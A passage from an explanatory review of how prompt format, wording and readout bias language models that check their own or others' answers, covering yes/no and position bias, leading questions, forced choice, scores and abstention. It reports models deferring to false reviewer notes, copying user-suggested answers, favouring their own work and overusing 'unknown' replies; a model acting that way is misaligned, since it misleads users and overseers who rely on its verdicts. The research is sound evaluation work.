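pull   = p₊ − p₋
```

Suppose a model endorses an action 80% of the time when "yes" means endorsement and 60% of the time when "no" does. On a scale from −1 to 1, its stance is 0.4 and its pull toward yes is 0.2. Averaging over the two forms cancels the pull, so it gives a fairer estimate of the model's stance than either question alone.

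The next step swaps the order in which the prompt lists "yes" and "no". A bias toward one word stays with that word, while a bias toward the first option shifts to whichever word is now listed first.

```
word     = (pull with Yes first + pull with No first) / 2
position = (pull with Yes first − pull with No first) / 2
```

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall pull, −0.91 when "yes" came first. Of this, −0.70 came from a strong preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for whichever option came last. The estimate rests on fewer complete sets of replies than Huang planned.

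Because "no" is both a word and a negative verdict, a model that prefers "no" could be favoring either one. In the last step, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels, A and B, and independently varied the direction of the question, which label stood for the affirmative reply, and which reply came first. With all three balanced, any remaining preference for the affirmative reply must be tied to the verdict itself.

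For Sonnet 4.5, this verdict effect was close to zero, so its apparent tendency to reject was a preference for a particular word and position. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had an overall pull of only −0.08 on the yes-or-no questions but a verdict effect of +0.42, which means it chose the affirmative reply about 71% of the time, where a balanced model would choose it half the time. The effect also appeared with other labels, such as 1 and 2. A test that only reversed yes-or-no questions would have ranked GPT-5.6-Luna among the least biased models.

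A model can have a strong preference for affirming that barely shows in its answers if a preference for the word "no" offsets it. A self-check that always uses "yes" and "no" would then be little affected. But the preference for affirming could appear when a developer switches to lettered options, so a test done with one set of labels is a poor guide to results with another.

Huang also found that the pulls were strongest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided, so the analysis fits two numbers to each model, one for how far the form of the question shifts it and one for how firmly it commits on either side of its tipping point. GPT-5.4-mini was undecided on 17 of the 18 main dilemmas and still showed almost no pull from the choice of word, so it seems robust to that change. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small overall pull, but it was undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fit suggested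 that its firm opinions masked large opposing pulls. A verifier could look robust for the same reason if it were tested only on answers that were obviously right or wrong.

The number of trials makes the study look more precise than it is. Its main results rest on 18 dilemmas, and its confidence intervals aren't corrected for the many comparisons. These limitations probably don't undermine the largest effects, but they may undermine the smaller ones.

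### Letting the model answer in its own words

To address this problem, Huang removed the fixed answers ("yes", "no" or letters) and had the models write what they would do in each dilemma. A second model then read each response and recorded which course the first model had chosen, or that it had chosen neither.

Two transcribing models from different families read 23,035 of these replies, and both found a clear decision in 97.5% of them. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. Every disagreement was about whether the reply made a commitment at all, so they never recorded opposite decisions. The transcribed decisions also matched the models' own ratings of the same dilemmas fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.87.

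For a self-check, this would mean asking the model to assess its answer in its own words and having a second model record the verdict. The second model wouldn't need to know the right answer, because it would only report the verdict stated in the text. Huang's results don't show that such verdicts would be more accurate, since a model can state a mistaken judgement clearly.

### Questions that ask for agreement

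A question's wording can also hint at a particular answer. Takayama and colleagues found that many models answered yes more often when a question included an agreement-seeking expression. They traced some of this tendency to the models' initial training and found that post-training didn't fully remove it.

The effect of a leading question depends heavily on its phrasing. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as naming a cat. Parikh tested both options in each decision, so a model's real preference between them cancelled out. In the main wording, models agreed 48% of the time when the question was neutral ("Is Luna the better choice?"), 41% when it ended in a confident tag ("Luna is the better choice, right?") and 68% when it ended in a tentative one ("maybe?").

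Older models tended to agree more when the question ended in "right?", while newer ones agreed less. The newer models seem to be reacting to that particular wording rather than to leading questions in general, because they agreed more when the user expressed the preference differently. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

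The measured effect also depends on the neutral question. When that question was "Should I go with Luna?", agreement on it rose to 71%, and the confident tag lowered agreement by 17 points instead of 7. When the prompt named both cats, the average effect nearly disappeared. A study of leading self-checks could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which neutral question it uses.

There is no correct choice between two cat names, so a hint can sway the model more here than it would on a factual answer the model is sure about. But for answers near the verifier's cutoff, a developer still has good reason to avoid leading questions in either direction, such as "This is right, isn't it?" or "Surely there's a mistake here?"

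### Telling the verifier to be critical

Models tend to accept their own mistakes. Telling the verifier to be critical because the answer may be wrong may make it reject more wrong answers, but also more right ones, like the stricter prompt in the 1,000-answer example. A study therefore needs to report both how often the verifier accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri measured how much a single sentence can change the verdicts of three models judging other models' mathematics. With one sentence, they told the judges that such solutions rarely contain subtle errors and that reviewers are criticized more for false reports than for missed errors. This lowered the false rejection rate by 13.9 percentage points for Ministral-3-14B and 4.1 for Qwen3.6-27B. The 1.8-point effect on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could be due to chance.

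A sentence urging strictness raised the false rejection rate of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 12.3 points. But a plain restatement raised it by 6.8 points, so more than half of the increase may have been unrelated to strictness. None of these sentences had much effect on two Gemma models. The test used only correct solutions, so it can't show whether the strict wording also helped the model catch more errors.

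In their main experiment, the researchers measured both kinds of error when a judge had already audited and repaired a different solution. The table shows the error rates without that earlier exchange and the change, in percentage points, with it.

| Judge | False rejection rate | Change | False acceptance rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% | −2.8 | 9.2% | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% | −3.5 | 9.9% | +1.6 |
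| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% | −6.5 | 3.1% | +1.2 |

All three judges were already too strict, and Ministral rejected more than two thirds of the correct solutions. Its rates correspond to a d' of about 1.4, which means it distinguished right from wrong solutions moderately well, and a c of about +1.2, which means its threshold for accepting one was far too high. Telling it to be critical would probably make it less useful. The small models in Jin and colleagues' medical study, however, accepted 71% of their own wrong answers, so they have room to become stricter.

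When a model judges answers strictly, its rejections may be mistakes rather than responses to subtle flaws. One of the researchers examined 50 correct solutions that Ministral had rejected and found that 41 of the rejections were mistaken, while another 8 were defensible on a stricter reading. In one case, Ministral's output described a calculation as correct but still flagged the step.

Raising the stakes can reduce a model's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, as measured by d'. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also added sentences about what would happen after the check, for example that the judge would have to correct the solution itself. In the two Qwen models, d' changed significantly in 13 of these comparisons after statistical correction, and it fell in all 13.

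There is less evidence from models checking their own answers. Phalod compared the audit and default wordings mainly by how well models ranked answers with each, which doesn't show whether the audit wording also made models reject more answers.

*SVSR* (2026) compares two ways of verifying solutions to problems that combine images and text. When the model solved the problem again, it tended strongly to confirm the answer. When it looked for a contradiction, its verdicts were more balanced but less accurate overall. The lower accuracy doesn't by itself show that looking for contradictions is worse, because a tendency to answer "correct" raises accuracy when most answers are right.

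*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) uses a prompt that casts the model as "a highly skeptical, rigorous reasoner", but only on retries. The paper warns of a "paranoia tax", where a judge rejects valid reasoning because it is brief. It recommends keeping the rules for criticism few and not demanding unnecessary proofs.

### Asserting a fault instead of asking for a check

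"Check this carefully for errors" and "this answer contains an error" have very different effects on a verifier, though both may seem like ways to make it stricter. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied four judges that assessed work by AI agents and could run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers added one sentence saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and found either that it failed or that it met every requirement.

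Each judge assessed each case three times without the sentence and three times with it, and the majority verdict counted. The sentence always contradicted the judge's original verdict. When that verdict was correct, the sentence overturned it in up to 40% of cases, depending on the judge and dataset. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten of these correct verdicts.

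False claims of failure overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than false claims of success did on four of the five datasets, so the judges were more easily led to a false rejection than to a false acceptance. These figures can't be used to calculate d' because each case received only the note that opposed the judge's verdict.

In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked which kinds of error a failed attempt contained. It marked many more errors when told that a particular error was present than when told to look for one, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". A note that named a reviewer but made no claim had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. A developer who wants a careful check should therefore ask for one without suggesting what it will find.

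When the judges wrongly reversed a correct verdict, they had often investigated and stated the right conclusion before deferring to the note. This happened in 67% of Sonnet 4.6's wrong reversals and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Simple countermeasures reduced these errors but also removed useful corrections that a note had prompted.

Most of these results are about judging in general, but in two of the datasets Sonnet 4.6 was judging its own work. In those datasets, false notes overturned fewer of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts than of Opus 4.7's. Brown and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4.6 may have favoured its own work, though the two judges could differ for other reasons.

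### Asking "are you sure?"

"Are you sure?" invites the model to give a new answer instead of a verdict. It still works as a self-check if keeping the answer counts as accepting it and changing it counts as rejecting it. Keeping a wrong answer is then a false acceptance, and abandoning a right one is a false rejection.

*Not One Belief* (2026) tested several follow-ups on small open models that had just answered a question. Asking the question again corrected almost no errors. A bare challenge, "I think that's wrong", made the answers unstable without steering them toward the right one. Naming the right answer corrected many errors, but naming a plausible wrong answer made the models abandon many right answers. In 70% to 91% of the cases where naming the right answer corrected an error, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B had copied that answer word for word.

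A test of "are you sure?" is therefore misleading if the challenge also supplies an answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) measures how often a model adopts the answer a user names, whether right or wrong. Llama-3.1-8B switched more than 95% of the time when it had answered wrongly and the user named the right answer. This would look like excellent error correction in a test that challenged only wrong answers, but a model that simply copied the user would do at least as well.

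Models that judge other models' work respond to content in a similar way. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, adding a plain explanation for a wrong answer lowered the rate at which 14 judges rejected it by an average of 12.7 percentage points. Deliberately persuasive language lowered it by 12.5 points. When the judges had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without seeing an explanation, adding a plausible one made them accept it 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for an explanation that gave no support for the answer.

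## Does it matter whether the model says yes or no, picks an option or gives a score?

A developer can ask for the same judgement in at least four formats. The model can say yes or no about one answer, reply with a lettered label such as (A) True or (B) False, choose between two candidate answers, or give a score that software compares with a threshold. For the peach question, a forced choice and a score look like this:

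```
Question: What U.S. state produces the most peaches?
Answer A: California
Answer B: Georgia
Which answer is correct? Answer only "A" or "B".
Answer:
```

```
Question: What U.S. state produces the most peaches?
Proposed answer: California produces the most peaches of any U.S. state.
How likely is the proposed answer to be correct? Give a number from 0 to 100.
Answer:
```

| Format | California passes if the reply is | Main weakness |
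|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Yes" | The model may favour one of the words |
| Lettered labels | "A", meaning True | The model may favour a letter or a position |
| Forced choice | "A", meaning California | The same, and the model can't reject both answers |
| Score | at or above a threshold, such as 80 | Scores bunch together near the top |

Replacing words with letters can make little difference. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, had three models judge whether conclusions were true or false given some premises. Accuracy changed by at most about 4 percentage points when the permitted replies were A, B and C instead of True, False and Unknown. The arbitrary letters in Villuri and colleagues' experiment sometimes did far more harm. Both studies tested judging in general, rather than models judging their own answers.

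### Why forced choice removes the readiness to say yes

When a model must choose between California and Georgia, a general tendency to say yes raises the evidence for both by the same amount. The choice depends on the difference between the two, so it stays the same.

Signal detection theory predicts how often each format gives the correct result. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a yes-or-no verifier does best with its cutoff halfway between the two groups' averages. Each average is then d'/2 from the cutoff. In a forced choice between one right and one wrong answer, the verifier compares two uncertain amounts of evidence. Their difference averages d', and its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of independent quantities add up. The verifier is correct whenever the difference is above zero. For a d' of 1.28, as in the earlier example of 1,000 answers, this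 gives:

```
yes or no:      Φ(d'/2)  = Φ(0.64) ≈ 74%
forced choice:  Φ(d'/√2) = Φ(0.91) ≈ 82%
```

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, the inverse of z. Prompts A and B in that example had different criteria but the same d', so the prediction for both is 82%.

As before, the calculation assumes normal distributions with equal spreads. It also assumes that the amounts of evidence for the two candidates are independent, that exactly one candidate is right, and that the verifier has no preference for a position or letter. If an unfamiliar question lowers the evidence for both candidates, the shared drop cancels out when the verifier compares them, and forced choice does better than the formula predicts.

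The forced choice adds 8 points because it gives the model two answers to compare and the information that one of them is right. The model is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since d' is the same in both calculations. Two separate yes-or-no checks also succeed 82% of the time under these assumptions if the software picks the answer with the higher probability of "Yes". If the software has only the final verdicts, it has to guess whenever both answers pass or both fail, and its success rate drops back to 74%.

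To compare the formats fairly, a researcher can convert each result to d'. For a forced choice, d' is √2 times the z-score of the proportion correct. A verifier that picks the right answer 78% of the time therefore has a d' of about 1.09, lower than an unbiased yes-or-no verifier with 74% accuracy would have.

Someone can also do well on a forced choice without being able to recognise every option. *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem in perception experiments. A person who notices signals only on the left can still do well by answering "right" whenever they see nothing there. Similarly, a model that knows a lot about Georgia's peaches could pick California by elimination, even if it couldn't confirm California when asked about that answer alone.

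### When position decides the verdict

Forced choice replaces one bias with another, because the model may favour an answer because it comes first or because it comes second. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had four small open models compare 534 pairs of responses from an existing benchmark, then swapped the order and asked again. Between 31% and 50% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model. Random variation can't explain this, because no verdict changed when the models judged 100 of the pairs again in the same order, while swapping the order changed 19 to 47 of those verdicts.

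*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a similar range on 1,120 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 44% and Llama 3 8B on 76%. Both studies tested how models judge answers in general, not specifically their own.

The direction of position bias varies. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports tests by the Collective Intelligence Project in which eight models chose "Response B" about 61% of the time overall. Changing the labels, such as from "Response A" to "(A)", could shift that rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. Labels with no natural order, such as "ID_123", reduced the preference but often didn't remove it. With one style of label, telling the models to avoid position bias increased their preference for the second option by more than 5 percentage points.

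*BayesJudge* (2026) had models choose between two summaries, showing each pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's choice depended on the order for 908 pairs. It picked the summary shown second both times in 87% of these pairs, and the one shown first both times in only one pair. GPT-4o-mini also strongly favored the second summary. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choice depended on the order for 142 pairs, and it favored the second summary much less strongly than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

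Yagubyan reports the opposite for GPT-4o-mini, with "A", described as the first response, winning the majority on 21 of 29 questions. However, most verdicts stayed the same even though the study shuffled the order between runs. If "A" refers to a particular response rather than a position, the result may partly reflect response quality.

### Swapping the order

The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and translate each letter back into the answer it stood for.

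| California is A | Georgia is A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | "B" | California both times |
| "B" | "A" | Georgia both times |
| "A" | "A" | The choice follows the first position or the letter A |
| "B" | "B" | The choice follows the second position or the letter B |

Only the top two rows count as a verdict. In an invented case, suppose a verifier has a d' of 1.28 and a preference for the first answer worth one unit of evidence, which makes it pick the first answer about 68% of the time. With a single, randomly chosen order, it picks the right answer 76% of the time, so the preference removes most of the advantage that choosing between two answers has over an unbiased yes-or-no check.

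Now suppose the model judges 1,000 pairs of answers in both orders, and the evidence for each answer stays the same. It picks the right answer both times in 578 pairs, the wrong one both times in 54, and changes its choice in 368. When the two verdicts agree, they are right 91% of the time.

Flipping a coin for the remaining 368 pairs brings accuracy back to 76%, the same as asking once. If the model's probabilities are available, the software can add up the evidence from both orders before choosing. This cancels the position preference and raises accuracy to 82%.

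Agreement between the two orders was a weaker sign of a correct verdict in Shaik and colleagues' experiment. The verdict from the original order matched the benchmark's on only 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping the order made no difference, and on 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did. A model that gives the same verdict in both orders isn't simply favoring a position, but it may still favor the wrong answer.

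Asking twice also takes twice as much compute. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to predict from the first run whether a swap would change the verdict. Its AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.85. The classifier might help a developer decide which pairs to repeat, but only if they have access to those activations.

Many evaluations count a disagreement as a tie, which can be a mistake when one answer is clearly right. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), this rule improved Gemini Flash's results by 4.7 percentage points. But on deliberately misleading items, it lowered every model's results by 3 to 13 points because it threw out correct verdicts. A prompt that asked for reasoning and listed the grading criteria produced fewer disagreements.

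In a self-check, a disagreement is better treated as unresolved. The system can withhold the answer, generate another candidate or use a more specific test. If it must answer, it can keep its original answer but shouldn't report that the answer passed.

### When there is no rival, or no right answer

A forced choice needs a second answer, which in a self-check usually comes from the same model. In the peach example, three of GPT-4.1's four extra answers also named California, so those three offered no real alternative. A developer can ask the model for a different answer, but if that answer is implausible, the test becomes too easy.

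Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and writes two independent answers to each of a set of equally hard questions. Both answers are right for 49% of questions, one is right for 42% and both are wrong for 9%. If the model is then forced to choose between the two answers, and chooses correctly 82% of the time when only one is right, the share of right final answers rises from 70% to about 83%. But the model also has to choose an answer when both are wrong. In practice, this would happen more than 9% of the time because mistakes cluster on hard questions.

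Running a yes-or-no check on the winner can catch some of these cases, but the earlier choice makes that check harder because the winner of two wrong answers is the one with more evidence in its favour. If a single wrong answer passes 20% of the time, as with Prompt B, the winner of two independent wrong answers passes 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). With Prompt A, the rate rises from 50% to 75%. A developer who combines the two checks should therefore measure false acceptances on the winners.

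Adding a reply such as "neither" solves the problem only if the model picks it when both answers are wrong and not otherwise. It also brings back the criterion that forced choice removed, because the result now depends on how weak both answers must be before the model rejects them. Sridharan and colleagues recommend including trials with no signal, where the correct response is to choose nothing. The equivalent for a self-check is to include pairs in which both answers are wrong and record how often the model still picks one.

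### Scores that bunch together

A score should give more information than a yes or no, and it lets the developer choose the cutoff, but models often use only a small part of the scale. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5 used only about 20 different values when it rated other models' responses from 0 to 100. Two similar responses to the same prompt got identical scores about two thirds of the time.

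In an example from *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to a programming problem, 4 of them right, and then scored each one separately from 1 to 10. It gave 12 of the 16 a 10. At least 8 of those 12 were wrong, so no threshold on the scores could separate all the right solutions from the wrong ones.

The length of an answer can also affect its score. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, found that GPT-4o gave very low scores to one-word answers on questions without an agreed answer. The low scores may be reasonable, because the judging prompt asked about helpfulness and depth as well as accuracy. But they are still a reason not to use a general quality score to check a short factual answer such as "California".

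Models can also give scores above the middle of the scale more often than they say yes. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models play the part of survey respondents. When the models rated their support for statements from 0 to 10, 74.5% of their replies fell on the supportive side. When they had to answer yes or no, 60.7% were supportive.

The models also judged whether news headlines were positive. The share of positive judgements fell from 39.9% on a six-point scale to 24.6% with two neutral labels, K and L. The labels swapped meanings in half the trials, so a preference for one letter can't explain the drop. With yes-or-no labels, the models also favoured "No", and the share of positive judgements rose to 59.3% when "No" meant positive.

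The models' ratings on the scale had no consistent lean compared with people's ratings of the headlines, but their binary judgements leaned negative, which suggests that the binary format caused the bias. The models weren't checking their own answers in these tests, and many are too lenient when they do, so a yes-or-no format won't necessarily make a self-check stricter. But a developer who replaces "yes" with "at least 5 out of 10" should expect the threshold for accepting an answer to change.

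The symbols on a scale can also affect the score. Padolsey reports that the same item received an average sexism rating of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 3.17 on a scale from A to E. But the lettered scale put the most severe rating first, so its direction may have contributed to the difference as well as the letters. Small changes in judgement are also more likely to show on a wider scale, as they did in JudgeSense's coherence ratings.

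### An early comparison of the formats

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, compared several ways for a model to check its own answers. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the researchers measured how much more accurate the answers were after filtering. They tested four methods:

- **Probability of "Correct".** The model judged an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect" without reasoning first, and the filter kept the answers with the highest probability of "Correct".
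- **Reasoned verdict.** The model wrote a short justification and then a binary verdict.
- **Reasoned score.** The model wrote a short justification and then a score from 1 to 10.
- **Tournament.** The model compared two answers at a time, and the winners went on to the next round.

The table shows the gain in percentage points for five of the models. The filter on the probability of "Correct" kept roughly the top fifth of answers to each question, the score filter kept answers that scored at least 8, and the tournament ran for five rounds.

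| Model | Accuracy before filtering | Probability of "Correct" | Reasoned verdict | Reasoned score | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | +7.4 | +4.1 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | −5.6 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +3.2 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 70.3% | −2.0 | +3.1 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | +4.8 | +3.6 | +2.5 | +6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.7% | +6.8 | +3.3 | +2.7 | −0.4 |

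The probability of "Correct" gave some of the largest gains but also the largest loss. For Qwen-1.5 14B, the result ranged from −5.6 to +2.4 points depending on the cutoff. The reasoned methods gave smaller gains but helped all five models.

Song and colleagues also report relative gains, which compare the improvement with how much was possible on each question. For the 14B model, these are −15.5% for the probability of "Correct" and +7.8% for the reasoned verdict. In another table, they label −6.1 and +1.8 as relative gains, but those figures appear to be percentage points.

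The results don't show that one format is better than another, because the methods differed in other ways too. The probability method used token probabilities without reasoning, while the reasoned methods used a single written reply, so the effect of reasoning can't be separated from the effect of how the verdict was read. The prompts for the reasoned methods also included an instruction to be critical. The filters weren't equally strict either, since five rounds of a tournament leave only one answer in 32.

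The study's setup also differs from the self-checks people run today. Its main experiments all used base models and prompts with four worked examples. Results from a few post-trained models were less regular.

The paper's most useful finding may be that the methods often rated different answers as good. Correlations between their outputs were generally low, and highest between variants of the same method. A model's verdict on an answer therefore depended heavily on the format, even when two formats improved accuracy by similar amounts.

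The methods are useful in combination because they overlap little. For Qwen-1.5 7B, keeping only answers that passed both the probability filter and the reasoned verdict gave a gain of 9.0 points, compared with 7.5 for the filter alone and 4.0 for the verdict alone. Some of that gain may come simply from keeping fewer answers. For the 14B model, however, adding the reasoned verdict to the probability filter still left a loss of 5.7 points.

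In the tournaments, the models chose the first answer 56% of the time on average. Song and colleagues saw no serious position bias in this, but the standard deviation across models and rounds was 12 points, so some models favored one position much more strongly than the average.

### Judging answers alone or together

More recent studies of post-trained models mostly favour judging answers together. Singh and colleagues had models score their own solutions from 1 to 10, either one at a time or in pairs. In pairs, the model could compare the two solutions but still gave each its own score, so this wasn't a pure forced choice. The system then picked the best of 16 solutions.

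On a set of programming problems, comparing solutions in pairs raised the accuracy of the selected solutions from 66.1% to 73.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 39.4% to 46.1% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among eight of its own fixes for each of 300 real software problems. It solved 33.3% of them when it compared the fixes in pairs and 28.3% when it scored each fix separately. Always taking the first fix solved 26.3%.

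Pairing allowed up to three comparisons per solution, so extra computation may explain part of these gains. But pairing still did better than separate scoring when both used the same total number of model calls. With 64 calls per problem for writing and checking solutions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on the programming sets with pairs and 33% with separate scores.

Landesberg's results suggest that much of the benefit of direct comparison comes from breaking ties. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of responses written by other models. Scoring each response separately produced ties on 59.8% of the pairs, while comparing the two directly produced ties on only 3.9%, even though the prompt allowed them. The share of pairs judged correctly, counting each tie as half, rose from 60.5% with separate scores to 80.6% with direct comparison.

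GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in 3,662 pairs where the reference scores differed. When it compared the responses directly, it chose the one with the better reference score in 78.5% of these pairs, so it could often tell apart responses that it had scored equally. However, direct comparison didn't always do better than separate scoring in Landesberg's stricter tests, which used four candidates and a limited budget.

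A direct comparison can also produce a winner when the answers are about equally good. In Yagubyan's study, the average scores of the paired responses differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet both models usually picked a winner. The responses averaged above 9, so the scale may have hidden real differences, as it did for GPT-5. But the study had no right answers to check the choices against, so some of them may have been based on trivial differences. Earlier work summarised in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that paired judgements agree better with people's but are more easily swayed by length and tone.

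Scoring solutions in larger groups can also work. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had models score their own solutions in random groups of four, and repeated the scoring with new groups. On mathematics and puzzles, this picked a right solution 2 to 7 percentage points more often than the better of two alternatives, scoring each solution separately or using Singh and colleagues' method. On programming problems, all three methods were about equally accurate. Groups of eight introduced more consistent errors on the programming problems, perhaps because the model had too much to compare at once.

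Their analysis also shows what no amount of repetition can fix. Let p be the probability that the model scores a particular wrong solution at least as high as a particular right one. This error can be split into two parts:

```
p = p² + p(1 − p)
```

The researchers call p² the squared bias and p(1 − p) the variance. If p is 0.5, the model prefers the wrong solution half the time, and averaging more scores may help. If p is close to 1, the variance is near zero, but the model prefers the wrong solution almost every time, so repeating the check will usually give the same wrong result.

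As the researchers did more checking, the variance kept falling but the bias levelled off. They estimate that the bias would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same problem when it chose among eight of its own attempts at command-line tasks. Its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below what it would have achieved by always picking a successful attempt when there was one.

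### Letting the model say it is unsure

An "unsure" option lets a verifier avoid guessing, but models can use it far too often. Ling and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 1,000 conclusions, half true and half false, all of which could be settled from the premises. Adding "Unknown" to the allowed answers lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time.

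The models chose an irrelevant third option, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", almost as often as one that expressed uncertainty, and one model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. When Ling and colleagues removed the third option and repeated the questions the models had avoided, the models answered about 66% correctly. The researchers conclude that models partly imitate the form of an uncertain reply even when they can answer.

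The published averages also show that these replies reflect some real uncertainty. Without the "Unknown" option, the models got 79% of all the questions right but only 66% of the ones they later avoided, so the avoided questions were harder than average. With the option, about 91% of their answers other than "Unknown" were right. That could work well for a self-check that withholds doubtful answers, if the developer can accept losing a third of the verdicts.

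Other models rarely decline to choose. GPT-5 almost never called a tie in Landesberg's comparisons. Radharapu and colleagues tested five models on questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The models took sides much more often when judging two arguments than when answering the question themselves, although both prompts offered a neutral reply. In an initial test without the neutral option, GPT-4o rarely stayed neutral.

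A judge that is allowed to answer "unsure" can look more accurate just by skipping the hardest cases, so its results need to include both the accuracy of its verdicts and the share of answers it judged. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for example, leaves abstentions out of its accuracy figures. The figures for two judges that could abstain are therefore based on 208 and 202 judgements, while those for judges that had to give a score are based on 225.

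## How is the model's reply turned into a yes or no?

Every self-check needs a readout, which is a rule for turning the model's output into accept or reject. Two sensible readouts can give opposite verdicts on the same output. Suppose a prompt asks whether a proposed answer is correct and allows only "True" or "False", and the model assigns these probabilities to the first token of its reply.

| First token | Probability |
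|---|---|
| "False" | 0.30 |
| "True" | 0.28 |
| "The" | 0.20 |
| "true" | 0.07 |
| All others | 0.15 |

Here is what six common readouts make of it.

| Readout | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest first token | Takes the most probable token | "False", so reject |
| Two exact words | Compares "True" with "False" | 0.28 against 0.30, so reject |
| Summed spellings | Adds up the variants of each word, then compares | 0.35 against 0.30, so accept |
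| Search | Finds a verdict word in the written reply and compares probabilities at that position | Depends on whether it adds up spellings |
| Parsed verdict | Reads the written reply | "False" at temperature zero, so reject |
| Majority vote | Samples several replies and counts the verdicts | Varies from run to run |

Software often expresses the comparison as a normalised score, which is the share of "True" in the probability that falls on either word:

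```
P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)) = 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.30) ≈ 0.54
```

With the exact spellings alone, the score is 0.28/0.58, or 0.48, so at a cutoff of 0.5 the verdict depends on whether the small probability on "true" is counted. A designer who applies the same cutoff to P(True) without normalising would reject the answer either way, because even 0.35 is below 0.5.

Phalod used the summed version for self-checks, adding up the probabilities of forms in capitals and forms with a leading space before normalising. The prompt also ended with a space after "Answer:" to make tokenisation more predictable. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) had already described how different ways of writing the same answer split its probability.

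### When the first token isn't a verdict

Normalising ignores the 0.35 of probability that lies on neither word. A reply that starts with "The" might continue "The proposed answer is correct" or "The proposed answer is wrong". Acceptance would lead by 0.55 to 0.30 if every reply starting with "The" approved the answer, but rejection would lead by 0.50 to 0.35 if they all rejected it.

The normalised score doesn't show how much probability lies outside the permitted words. Probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 give a score of 0.67, and so do probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, where 97% of the probability lies elsewhere. A developer should record the total probability on the permitted words along with the score.

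*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the first token differs from the written answer. It tested six post-trained models on multiple-choice questions, so the models were answering questions rather than checking their own answers. One method took the option letter with the highest first-token probability, and the other used a trained classifier to read the whole reply. The table shows the results on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, with a prompt that asked for a single letter.

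| Model | Readouts disagree | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Changing the readout barely affected Mixtral's accuracy but changed about one in eleven of its answers. On opinion questions, the disagreement rate between readouts reached 66% for Llama 2 7B, partly because the model often refused to answer. Replies also opened with pleasantries such as "Sure". A stricter instruction usually reduced the mismatch, but an example that ended "Answer: C" backfired. The first-token readout then gave "C" for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strict instruction.

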